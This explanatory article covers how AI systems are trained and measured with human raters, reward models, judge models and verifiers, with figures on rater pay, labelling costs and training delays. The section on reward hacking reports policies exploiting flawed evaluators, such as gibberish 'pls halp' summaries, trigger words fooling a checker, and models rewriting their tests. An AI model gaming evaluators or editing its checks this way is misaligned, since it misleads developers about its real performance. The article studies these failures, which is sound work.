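# Human feedback and automated evaluation in AI training: cost, speed and what happens without human checks

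## How AI systems learn from judgements of their outputs

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its attempts at a task and using an algorithm to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use it late in training. Before that, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. It gains knowledge and learns to write fluently this way, but it continues texts and does not yet answer questions. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with more questions, about Germany and Italy. Developers correct this by training the model on example answers, and then train it further using judgements of its outputs.

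AI systems learn from judgements of their outputs because a good answer is often easier to recognise than to write. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that tone, politeness and harmlessness have no single correct response for a model to copy. Most people can still compare two candidate answers. Other models and ordinary programs can also supply the judgements.

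### One pass round the training loop

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team at OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. The team wanted summaries of fewer than 48 tokens that would convey a post faithfully to someone who could not read it. They started with a model that had already learnt to imitate the summaries people wrote of their own posts.

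In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, a term for whatever turns a situation into an action. Here the policy receives a post (the situation) and writes a summary (the action). One complete attempt, from prompt to final output, is called a rollout. The summary is then judged, and the judgement is converted into a reward, a single number for the whole text. The algorithm uses the reward to change the policy's parameters, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside the model. The policy then writes new, slightly different summaries, and the process repeats.

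The update depends on comparison. Suppose the policy writes four summaries of one post, and the judge accepts one and rejects three, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization, gives each rollout an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

The four scores have an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so the accepted summary gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. The algorithm makes the tokens of the accepted summary more likely and those of the others less likely, in proportion to these advantages. If the judge had accepted all four summaries, or none, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from that post. A useful judge therefore has to distinguish better from worse among the policy's current outputs.

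Stiennon and colleagues used the same loop with an older algorithm, which estimates the expected reward with an extra network. Each main training run took a million rollouts, too many for a person to judge each one. Instead, paid labellers compared pairs of summaries of the same post and chose the better one. The team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then ran the loop with the reward model as the judge. The full dataset held 64,832 human comparisons, so a single run used about fifteen rewards from the reward model for each human comparison.

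The reward model had learnt from a fairly narrow range of summaries, and nothing guaranteed sensible scores outside it. The team therefore subtracted a penalty from each reward:

total reward = reward model's score − β × log(probability of the summary under the policy ÷ its probability under the starting model)

The penalty grows as the policy comes to favour texts that the starting model would rarely have written. The number β sets its strength.

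### Training signal and measurement

Developers can use a judgement as a training signal, which changes the policy, or to measure whether the policy has improved, which leaves it unchanged. In the summarisation project, the reward model supplied the training signal, and human labellers measured the results by comparing the finished policies' summaries with those by the posts' authors. The labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with the reward model 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learnt only by imitation.

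Using the same judge to train a model and to measure its progress is risky. Training strengthens whatever scores well, including outputs that score well by mistake, and the developer will then count those mistakes as progress. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training a range of policies against an early reward model with different penalty strengths. With light training, people liked the summaries more. With further training, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually people tended to like the summaries less as the reward model scored them higher. Researchers call this over-optimisation. A developer who watched only the reward model's score would have kept training well past the best policy.

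The pattern is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that high scores correspond to real quality early in training. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where its scores are least reliable.

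Recent experiments separate the checker used to train a model from the one used to measure it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) track both the average reward from the imperfect checker that trains the policy and the average that an error-free checker would give the same outputs. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write short programs while deliberately corrupting the test results, then measured them with the uncorrupted tests on problems kept out of training. An evaluation set, meaning the tasks and scoring rules that developers use only to measure a model, needs unseen problems to guard against memorised answers and a different checker to guard against errors that the policy has learnt to exploit.

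A separate judge helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the training judge. The summarisation policies had learnt to write longer summaries, and people may favour a longer summary simply because it includes more. When the team corrected for length, the preference for their models fell by about five percentage points. People still chose the largest model's summaries over the authors' own about 65% of the time, so most of the improvement remained, but the uncorrected human comparisons had overstated it.

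### Four kinds of judge

A preference label records which of two outputs a person judged better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system using a reward learned from these labels. People can notice faults that nobody thought to list in advance, but labelling is slow. The summarisation training set took thousands of labeller hours.

Developers make a reward model by altering a language model to output a score and training it on preference labels. The reward model can then score any number of new outputs without further human work. In the summarisation project, the larger reward model was trained only on Reddit posts, but it agreed with labellers on 66.5% of comparisons between summaries of news articles, nearly as often as the labellers agreed with one another (66.9%).

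A judge model is a language model that receives written instructions and one or more outputs, and returns a score or a choice. Using its judgements as the reward in training is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Developers then don't need a new round of human labelling, but Wang and colleagues warn that the model being trained inherits the judge's blind spots and its biases about language.

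A verifier is a program that checks an output by rule, for example by comparing it with an answer key or by running unit tests, which are small automatic checks of whether code behaves as it should. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the results of such checks as the reward. Verifiers suit mathematics and programming far better than summaries. A program can count a summary's tokens, or the words it shares with a human-written one, as the standard metric ROUGE does. ROUGE agreed with the labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the imitation-trained models, but only about 50%, the rate expected by chance, for summaries from the policy trained with human feedback.

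Developers often combine these judges when training a model. Lambert describes how verifiers supplied the rewards for DeepSeek R1, an influential Chinese reasoning model, during long training runs on reasoning problems, and how a later stage added reward models for general preferences. Automatic judges still depend on people to label the comparisons, write the judge's instructions or decide what the right answer is.

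### Cost, delay and two kinds of error

Each judgement costs wages if a person makes it, or computing if a model or program does, plus a share of the cost of setting up the judge. A reward model's scores cost almost nothing apart from the labels used to train it. Each judgement also adds a delay between the end of a rollout and when its reward is ready. Stiennon and colleagues sent comparisons to their labellers in large batches and retrained between batches, so training never had to wait for a person to judge each rollout.

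The other two quantities are random error and systematic error. Both are kinds of mistake, meaning a departure from the ground-truth label, the trusted judgement (usually an expert's) that a cheaper judge is trying to match. Among outputs of the same true quality, random error doesn't depend on the particular task or output. A labeller who occasionally clicks the wrong button makes random errors. Systematic error depends on some feature of the task or output. For example, a labeller who always picks the longer summary is wrong whenever the longer summary is worse.

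More judgements reduce random error. Labellers in the summarisation project agreed with one another 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but required three times as many labels, and the team usually preferred to collect one label each on more comparisons. Some of the disagreement was not error. The researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of one set of comparisons, but on about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons.

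Repeating a measurement does not reduce systematic error. In one study, labellers made small edits to improve summaries. When an edit also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the study's larger reward model gave it the higher score only 62.6% of the time. Scoring the same pairs again would have produced the same results.

The difference matters a great deal in training. Take a judge that answers only yes or no. A false positive is a reward for a bad output, and a false negative is a refusal to reward a good one. If both happen at random 20% of the time, good outputs earn 0.8 on average and bad ones 0.2. The gap is 0.6 where a perfect judge would give 1. In general it equals

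J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

As long as J is above zero, the average reward still pushes training in the right direction, but more weakly. At zero the judge provides no information, and below zero its rewards push training in the wrong direction.

Experiments broadly support this. When Plesner and colleagues flipped all the test results for 20% of the groups of rollouts, the average final score stayed within one percentage point of the score from training with correct results, although their uncertainty range includes a loss of nearly three points. At 30% the loss was about two points, and at 40% performance dropped substantially. Flipping single rollouts did more harm than flipping whole groups at the same rate. Tolerance also varies between models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites one model that lost only about four points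 when 40% of rewards were flipped and another that collapsed at 30%.

Systematic errors can do much more harm, as Egashira and colleagues showed with long sums of decimal numbers. They altered a correct checker so that it also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learnt to open with it and still did most of the arithmetic correctly. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, against 85.6% with the correct checker. When the word was "python", the policy learnt to write something like computer code followed by a made-up result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. An untrained policy may seldom use the chosen word, so the checker's error rate can look very low before training begins. Systematic false negatives did far less harm. A policy that gets no reward for correct answers in one format can switch to another and keep improving.

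Gupta and Joshi also conclude from their 58 studies that the outcome depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether the policy can learn to trigger the error. A judge's accuracy on a fixed sample of outputs, the figure developers can most easily obtain, is therefore a weak guide to how the judge will behave in training.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator instead of doing the task. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* contains an early example, in which the team trained a policy too hard against the reward model. In one Reddit post, a user had left a password saved on a work computer, and a replacement was now spending the day watching Netflix. The policy's summary began "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons" and ended with "pls halp". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge,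 a roommate's rent and a wish to take up gymnastics were also long, misspelt complaints with a run of question marks in the middle and a plea at the end.

As Stiennon and colleagues observed, these texts still conveyed the rough gist of the posts, but they were plainly bad summaries. Yet the reward model scored them highly. Its known bias towards length probably contributed, and labellers can have compared few, if any, summaries like these. Some odd phrases happened to score well, the algorithm made them more likely, and after enough rounds they replaced ordinary prose, without the policy having to plan any of it.

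Over-optimisation and reward hacking overlap here. Over-optimisation means that quality falls while the score rises, and reward hacking is the behaviour that earns the score. Systems that can run programs and edit files have more ways to hack their rewards. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a study of such systems, calls reward hacking a persistent failure, and Wang and colleagues list cases in which a model rewrites the tests meant to check its work.

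People noticed the "pls halp" summaries because they were still reading the output. But judging all million rollouts of a single run would have taken about fifteen times as many human judgements as the project collected. Developers therefore have to decide which judgements they can stop asking people to make, and weigh the money and time saved against how much worse the system, or the measurement of it, becomes.

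## What a human judgement costs

Developers usually pay raters, the people who judge outputs, by the hour. The price of a set of human judgements therefore depends mainly on how many a project needs and how long each one takes. A fuller formula is

cost = (N × k × t × w × m) ÷ u + F

N is the number of judgements, k the number of raters who give each one, t the hours each rater needs per judgement, and w the hourly wage. Developers often hire raters through a data-labelling company, which charges m times the wage. The share of labels that are usable is u. F is the set-up cost of recruiting, vetting and training raters and writing their instructions.

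Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires professionals to train AI models, gives its average pay as $111 an hour, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS on pay in the trade. In experiments from 2017, people needed only three to five seconds to choose between two short video clips. At Mercor's average pay, 100,000 judgements would take about 111 hours and cost about $12,000 at four seconds each, or take about 16,700 hours and cost $1.85 million at ten minutes each. These estimates assume one rater per judgement and exclude the mark-up, rejected labels and set-up costs.

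A price per label is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the label took. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) uses an illustrative price of $5 per human judgement, compared with a cent or less for a language model's. At $5 each, human judgements of one round of 10,000 answers would cost $50,000. At Mercor's average wage, $5 pays for two minutes and 42 seconds of work. Another published comparison puts a human label at $0.67 and a language model's at $0.06. At the same wage, $0.67 pays for about 22 seconds.

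### Why longer outputs take longer to judge

A rater can compare two sentences in seconds. Comparing even short summaries takes longer, because the rater also has to know what the original text says. The total labeller hours in OpenAI's summarisation project work out at a minute or more per comparison.

Longer outputs take time to check as well as to read. Someone reviewing a change to a codebase (a program's full set of source files) has to work out how the change affects other files and probably has to run the code. A research plan is even harder to judge because its quality becomes clear only when somebody carries it out, so the rater has to predict the result from experience.

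Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, measured how long experts take to grade one kind of long output. Their 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own careers. Six leading language models answered each question, and the answers averaged about 7,500 words each. An expert needed about five hours to grade the six answers, or 50 minutes for each. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, reading alone would take three of the five hours. The expert spent the rest scoring each answer on five qualities, checking it against a list of five to ten requirements and ranking all six.

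| Time per judgement | Hours for 100,000 judgements | Wages at $111 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds (two short video clips) | 111 | $12,000 |
| 10 minutes (assumed) | 16,700 | $1.85 million |
| 50 minutes (one answer in EuroExec) | 83,300 | $9.25 million |

Two experts graded every answer in EuroExec, so the whole exercise took more than 4,000 hours. At Mercor's average hourly pay, comparing six models once would cost over $450,000 in wages. The experts received stipends based on early-career salaries, so the actual cost was probably lower.

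Ranking several answers produces more preference labels per hour than judging pairs one by one. A ranking of six answers contains 15 pairs, so five hours of grading gives one label every 20 minutes on average. The 15 labels are not independent, however, because misreading one answer can make five of them wrong.

It is easier to reduce the number of judgements than the time each one takes. When Arnal and colleagues drew random samples of 100 questions from their 413, the gap between each model and the next in the ranking was typically still statistically significant at the 1% level, so about a quarter of the work would have given the same order. But nobody knew that in advance, and closely matched models would have needed more questions.

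Set-up costs also rise as models improve, because raters learn nothing useful from tasks that every model gets right. The EuroExec experts needed about 30 attempts on average to write a question that a smaller language model could not mostly answer. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for the labelling company Surge AI, writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years. When he gives them to the latest ChatGPT, it produces the answer within half an hour, Dagens PS reports.

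### What raters earn and what customers pay

Long judgements also tend to need better-paid people. Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors, $60 to $150 for lawyers and $60 to $180 for finance specialists. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told *Fast Company* that the average was about $125, while the company's site gives $111. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports top rates of $1,000 an hour for some specialists.

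General raters earn much less. According to figures Mercor compiled from job sites, the average AI trainer makes $31 an hour and simple tasks pay $12 to $25. Mercor has an interest in that comparison because it recruits people by offering more. People can also receive less than the advertised rate. Dagens PS cites a report by the Finnish broadcaster Yle on a company that promised Swedish-speaking labellers at least €26 an hour, while workers in the industry said they earned as little as €3.

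Customers pay more than the expert's wage. Mercor charges a percentage fee, and its reported revenue is everything customers pay, including what it passes on to experts (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes financial documents that put that revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it, or $560 million, came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

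About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors, according to a Chinese account of the same documents, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Customers therefore pay roughly 1.5 times the wage, which raises the cost of the ten-minute example from $1.85 million to about $2.8 million. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, grew from 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company forecasts 56% by 2030, which would leave raters less than half of what customers spend.

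Mercor's figures are at least consistent with one another. Its site lists payouts of over $4 million a day, or nearly $1.5 billion a year. By June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year, and two-thirds of that is $1.3 billion. At the average wage, $4 million a day pays for about 36,000 hours of work.

Foody also told *Fast Company* that AI laboratories want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. He sells that work, and a reputation for scarcity helps to keep its price up. The experience of applicants and workers also gives reason to doubt a general shortage of educated raters. Mercor says it accepts only 1% to 2% of applicants, according to the Turkish news site Bianet. Bianet also interviewed a communications specialist whose project for a leading laboratory ran so short of tasks that she billed three hours in her last two weeks. Foody's claim could still be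 true if laboratories want particular specialists, such as cardiologists or research mathematicians, while many lawyers and writers compete for the remaining work.

Estimates of total spending are rough. In *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026), Dimitri Zabelin, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, values the industry at $17 billion or more. The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American labelling companies, according to a *Forbes* report summarised in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). *Forbes* got that figure from two entrepreneurs, who said they heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, so it is less reliable than Mercor's accounts. Such totals also include the work of experts who write tests and rubrics, so spending on judgements alone must be smaller.

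### How often raters agree

Paying experts for hours of careful work doesn't make them agree. Arnal and colleagues compared the experts' rankings using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

A τ of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 is the level expected by chance. Pairs of experts who ranked the same six answers had an average τ of 0.34. If there were no ties, they agreed about 67% of the time on which of any two answers was better. The summarisation labellers agreed at least as often, although they spent far less time on each comparison. Leading models' answers to an open question may be harder to tell apart than two summaries.

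Experts agreed slightly more when the questions were more specific. Rankings based on the checklist, where experts marked each requirement as met, partly met or missed, had a τ of 0.43. The least common combination of marks was one expert choosing "met" and the other "missed". Each expert was fairly consistent, as rankings from the same person's checklist, scores and stated preferences had a τ of 0.67 to 0.77 with one another. This means the experts mostly disagreed about what makes an answer good, rather than choosing carelessly.

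A developer can pay several raters for each judgement and take the majority view. If each is right with probability p and they make mistakes independently, a majority of three is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

Single labellers in the summarisation project matched the researchers 72% of the time. At p = 0.72, the formula gives 81% for a majority, but the project's actual majorities reached only 77%. Raters probably make mistakes on the same difficult cases, so a second and third opinion add less than the formula predicts.

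Some biases affect nearly everyone, so hiring more raters does not remove them. Lambert lists judging a response by its opening, preferring long or heavily formatted answers, and sycophancy, in which people favour answers that flatter or agree with them.

Disagreement between raters matters less when comparing whole models. In EuroExec, the ten harshest and the ten most lenient experts ranked the six models in nearly the same order, although the harshest barely distinguished between the top two. Averaging over many questions removes much of the individual variation, but it doesn't show whether any one answer was good. Judging a single answer requires either more raters or a clearer standard.

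### Rejected labels and rushed work

Developers also pay for labels they can't use. Lambert describes a typical small contract for preference labels, worth about $500,000 and delivered in weekly batches over six weeks. The developer spends the first weeks mostly finding out how raters interpret the instructions and correcting them, and teams expect to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones. They hope the model will improve by the fourth or fifth week. A team without a working training pipeline may not be able to tell whether the data helps, but must keep buying it until the contract ends. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on labels that never reached a final model.

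If a developer discards a third of the labels, each usable one costs 50% more. In the ten-minute example, combining that with three raters for each judgement and a mark-up of 1.5 raises the cost from $1.85 million to about $12.5 million, before set-up costs. Few projects would pay three experts for every item, but the example shows that the wage alone can be a small part of the price.

Vetting is expensive because some applicants lie. CzechCrunch's *Pád nejmladších self-made miliardářů světa* summarises a *Forbes* investigation in which former Mercor employees said North Korean operatives had used stolen identities to get past the company's checks. Some then worked on projects for American AI laboratories. In a separate case, an early employee registered their brother and father as experts and paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars. Mercor says that it recovered the money and that its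 clients lost nothing.

Honest raters may also do worse work when companies cut the time allowed for each task. The communications specialist who spoke to Bianet said that the client cut this time sharply and that she wasn't paid for tasks that ran over. The number of people on the project tripled, the grading criteria kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions. She also spent unpaid hours refreshing her screen to look for work.

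Under these terms, raters can lose money if they read everything but not if they skim. An expert given half an hour for a 7,500-word answer would have time to read it once at normal speed but not to check it. Raters will probably rely more on what they can see at a glance, such as length, layout and a confident opening, which is the kind of bias developers most want to avoid. This is an inference from the incentives. Workers' accounts can't show how much the cuts reduced accuracy. To measure that, a developer would have to give the same outputs to raters with different time limits.

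Time pressure also tempts raters to use AI. Labelling companies forbid this because customers are paying for human judgement, and many monitor workers' computers. One retail specialist's job was to write requests that a chatbot would get wrong. The target time per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She said she switched off the monitoring software, asked Copilot and ChatGPT for help, and used another chatbot to check whether the result sounded machine-written.

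A single admission doesn't show how common the practice is, and she was writing tasks rather than grading answers. But when a rater has a chatbot do the grading, the developer pays an expert's price for a judgement that costs one cent. The label also carries the chatbot's biases, and if several raters use the same chatbot, a majority vote will not remove them. A developer who then tests a judge model against these labels will overestimate how closely it matches human opinion.

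### Whose preferences the labels record

Mercor pays poets $150 an hour. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Foody presents "knowing what good looks like" as the scarcest resource. That view suits his business, but poetry does illustrate what developers are buying. Unlike a rater checking a sum, which has a correct answer whoever checks it, a poet who prefers one stanza to another supplies the standard itself. A cheaper judge can only imitate that standard after somebody has expressed it.

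Parts of more technical work also depend on values. Alice Chiao, a doctor who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford, grades medical answers for Mercor. She told Gold that she steps in when a response could be misleading, unsafe or "alarmist". Doctors can use medical knowledge to judge whether a child's fever is dangerous, but how much to worry the parent is partly a matter of values, and two good doctors might choose differently. Mercor's experts agree on a rubric with colleagues in their field before they grade, which settles some of these differences in advance. Raters then agree more often, but the labels no longer reflect the views of colleagues who were overruled.

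The cost formula treats such differences as noise, to be reduced by hiring more raters. Lambert considers it an open question whether developers should treat disagreement as noise or as information. He also asks whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values, whether labelling the same kind of thing for weeks changes their preferences, and whether their choices at work match those of the people who will use the model. Outsiders can rarely check, because companies keep their labels and most of their instructions private. A reward model trained on the labels will apply the raters' preferences, including any that users do not share, to millions of new outputs.

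## How waiting for judgements slows learning

A developer with enough money can hire more raters and get each batch of labels back sooner, but this does less to shorten the wait between one round of training and the next. Extra raters can't start on the next batch early, because the model being trained has to learn from the last round of judgements before it can produce better outputs for them to judge.

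### How long a training run takes

If every round of training waits for the one before, then

total time = rounds × (generation time + judging time + update time)

Suppose a project needs 50 rounds. In each round, generating outputs and updating the model take two hours of computing, and people take a week to return their judgements. A round then lasts 170 hours and the whole run 8,500 hours, or about 354 days. The computers are idle for all but 100 of those hours. With an automatic judge that takes ten minutes per round, the same 50 rounds take about 108 hours, or four and a half days, which is 78 times faster.

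More raters would help only up to a point, because somebody still has to send out each batch, answer questions about the instructions, chase the slowest raters and check the results. If that takes a day for each batch, however many raters there are, the run lasts at least 1,300 hours. A single judgement is also hard to split between people. The experts in EuroExec needed about 50 minutes for each long answer, so a run with 50 rounds of such judgements would take about 142 hours even if a separate expert were ready to judge each output.

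| Judging time per round | Time for 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| One week | 8,500 hours (354 days) |
| One day | 1,300 hours (54 days) |
| 50 minutes | 142 hours |
| 10 minutes | 108 hours |
| None | 100 hours |

Even an instant judge leaves 100 hours of computing. This is a case of Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in the 1960s that adding processors speeds up only the part of a calculation that they can share. In general,

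speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time that a step took, and s is how many times faster that step becomes. Human judging took 168 of every 170 hours, so p is about 0.988. Cutting judging from a week to ten minutes makes s about 1,008, and the formula gives the same 78-fold gain. As s grows, the speed-up approaches 1 ÷ (1 − p), which is 85 in this example.

Reducing judging time to ten minutes therefore achieves most of the possible time saving. Cutting it further to one minute would save another seven and a half hours over the run, whereas halving the computing time would save 50. Developers then have more reason to work on faster generation than on a faster judge. Ten minutes is optimistic for some kinds of work, because certain automatic tests run for hours.

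### Why fewer rounds are not enough

A developer could avoid most of the waiting by collecting all the labels at the start, but those labels would describe the outputs of a policy that training soon replaces. For example, a summariser might at first leave out the main point of each post, so raters' choices would mostly teach it to include the main point. A few rounds later it might always do so but have begun to invent details, which the old labels rarely cover because the old policy seldom invented any. A reward model trained on those labels has the same gap, which is one way over-optimisation begins.

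Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tested this on Atari video games and simulated robots. They trained a reward model on comparisons of short clips of the policy's behaviour. One version, in which they gathered every comparison at the beginning, performed poorly. In the table-tennis game Pong, the policy sometimes learnt to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. A program supplied the labels from the game's true score, so careless raters did not cause the failure. The reward model had learnt only part of what makes good play from the early clips.

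Large language models also need fresh labels. In a 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic compared policies trained on equal amounts of preference data, and people preferred the one whose data included comparisons of newer models' outputs. Meta warned in its 2023 paper on Llama 2 that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy starts producing a new kind of output. Meta therefore collected new labels on the latest version's outputs before training the next version.

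Cutting the example from 50 rounds to ten would shorten the human-judged run to 1,700 hours, or 71 days, but each set of labels would have to guide five times as much training. The right number of rounds depends on how fast the policy's behaviour changes. Christiano and colleagues needed a good reward model from the start, but they also had to keep correcting it as the policy encountered new situations, so they asked for labels throughout training at a falling rate. Each time the number of steps the policy had taken doubled, the rate of comparisons roughly halved.

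### Weekly batches and continuous labelling

In the early 2020s, each round of human feedback usually took about a week. Anthropic used fresh feedback to update its reward models and policies roughly weekly in the 2022 project. Meta also collected its Llama 2 comparisons in weekly batches, and it kept that schedule even as the batches grew about 45-fold, from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the 14th and last. Altogether it collected about 1.4 million comparisons and trained five successive versions of the chat model with reinforcement learning.

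Larger batches are still useful because they reduce random error and cover more kinds of request, so the policy may improve more in each round. But if a project discovers in week three that its raters are rewarding the wrong thing, it can only start collecting corrected labels then. The six-week contract that Lambert describes allows only a handful of such corrections.

Another approach is to keep training while people label. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at once, so that none had to stop for the others. The policy played and learnt from the current reward model, people compared clips of its recent play, and the reward model learnt from each comparison as it arrived. Before starting on the Atari games, the team first trained the reward model on clips from an untrained policy, because a policy that learns from an untrained reward model can pick up bad behaviour that it never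 unlearns.

When the steps overlap in this way, a round takes as long as its slowest step rather than the sum of all the steps. This suited the Atari runs, which each took about a day of computing and about five hours of human labelling, so people could finish their part without delaying the computing. The example with a week of judging would gain almost nothing, because overlapping two hours of computing with a 168-hour wait reduces the total only from 8,500 hours to 8,400.

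The developer could also avoid the wait by continuing to train the policy during that week. But at two hours per round, the policy would go through 84 rounds' worth of computing before the labels came back, and the labels would describe a much older version of it.

Human labelling also tends to be irregular. Contractors in the 2017 experiments worked at uneven rates, so labels sometimes bunched around a few stages of the policy's development. On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as or slightly worse than the same number of program-generated labels, and often matched a program-generated set 40% smaller. The researchers listed the uneven pace as one possible reason, along with mistakes and disagreements between contractors. In one robot task, learning was uneven because a single contractor departed from the usual schedule.

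### AlphaZero and almost instant judgement

In chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), the rules determine who has won, so a few lines of code can judge a finished game correctly in a tiny fraction of a second. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that David Silver and colleagues described in *Science* in 2018, learnt all three games by playing against itself. It started from random play, given only the rules. Before each move it searched through possible continuations, and after each game it learnt to predict both the moves its search had favoured and the final result.

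AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training, or about 1,400 a second. It overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours. A person taking one second to record each result would have needed about 12,200 hours, or nearly 17 months without a break.

AlphaZero trained on Go for 13 days, playing 140 million games. It could judge a finished Go game with as little computing as a chess game, but it completed only about 125 games a second because Go games are longer and each move takes more computing. Playing the games had come to limit the speed of training, as Amdahl's law predicts. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to play the games and far fewer to train the network.

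In chess, winning is the goal, so AlphaZero's results measured what its developers wanted, however long training continued. Few tasks are like this. A program that could score essays in a microsecond would allow just as many rounds of training, but any systematic error in its scores could affect the policy over millions of those rounds.

### Does faster evaluation speed up AI research as a whole?

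AI research also proceeds in rounds, in which a researcher has an idea, writes the code, runs an experiment, interprets the result and decides what to try next. Automatic evaluation shortens some of these steps, and AI agents (models that can use tools and work through a task independently) have begun to shorten others. The steps that remain slow limit how much this speeds up research as a whole.

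OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company was running more experiments per researcher in August than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI nonetheless expected overall progress to grow more slowly than the number of experiments, because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort and because experiments need computing power. Available computing power had also grown since 2025, so the increase in experiments can't be attributed to AI agents alone.

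In November OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. It estimates how often agents complete tasks that researchers give them, without human help. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, 35% of those to launch a run and 25% of those to write code for the systems that serve models to users.

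Building automatic evaluation was among the weaker areas for OpenAI's agents. They succeeded at only 29% of tasks that involved creating environments for training and testing models, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The article also reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, so the success rates could rise or fall without any change in the agents' ability.

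These figures measure individual parts of research. The same article also reports the overall pace, as measured by OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. OpenAI's best models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI, the research group that created the index, put the rate for the field at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, but the difference is modest and the two calculations cover different periods.

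OpenAI also measures how well its models predict text they have not seen. This measure changed more sharply, improving at a steeply accelerating rate in 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI credited the improvement mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation.

Google DeepMind was more cautious in its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". "End-to-end" means the whole process, from an idea to a better model. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian account of the report, describes the evidence. DeepMind questioned 12 senior managers and specialists and tracked its models on an index of 92 tests. The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared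 with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant.

That rise is about 30% faster than before, so the test does not rule out a real but moderate speed-up. A few months of scores from a small number of models can reveal only a large change. Argon scored above the earlier trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power. Comparing OpenAI's task success rates with DeepMind's headline finding therefore overstates how much the two companies differ on the measures closest to overall progress.

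AI can write most of a laboratory's code without greatly speeding up its research, so the share of code it writes is a poor guide to the pace. At DeepMind, AI wrote more than 75% of production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person's corrections. Researchers left the remaining 11.9% entirely to agents in September, up from 7.5% in April. If those changes had represented 11.9% of all research time, and agents had made them instantly, Amdahl's law would allow a speed-up of only about 1.14 times. This is a rough estimate, because code changes are an imperfect stand-in for research time and agents also save time on changes that people finish.

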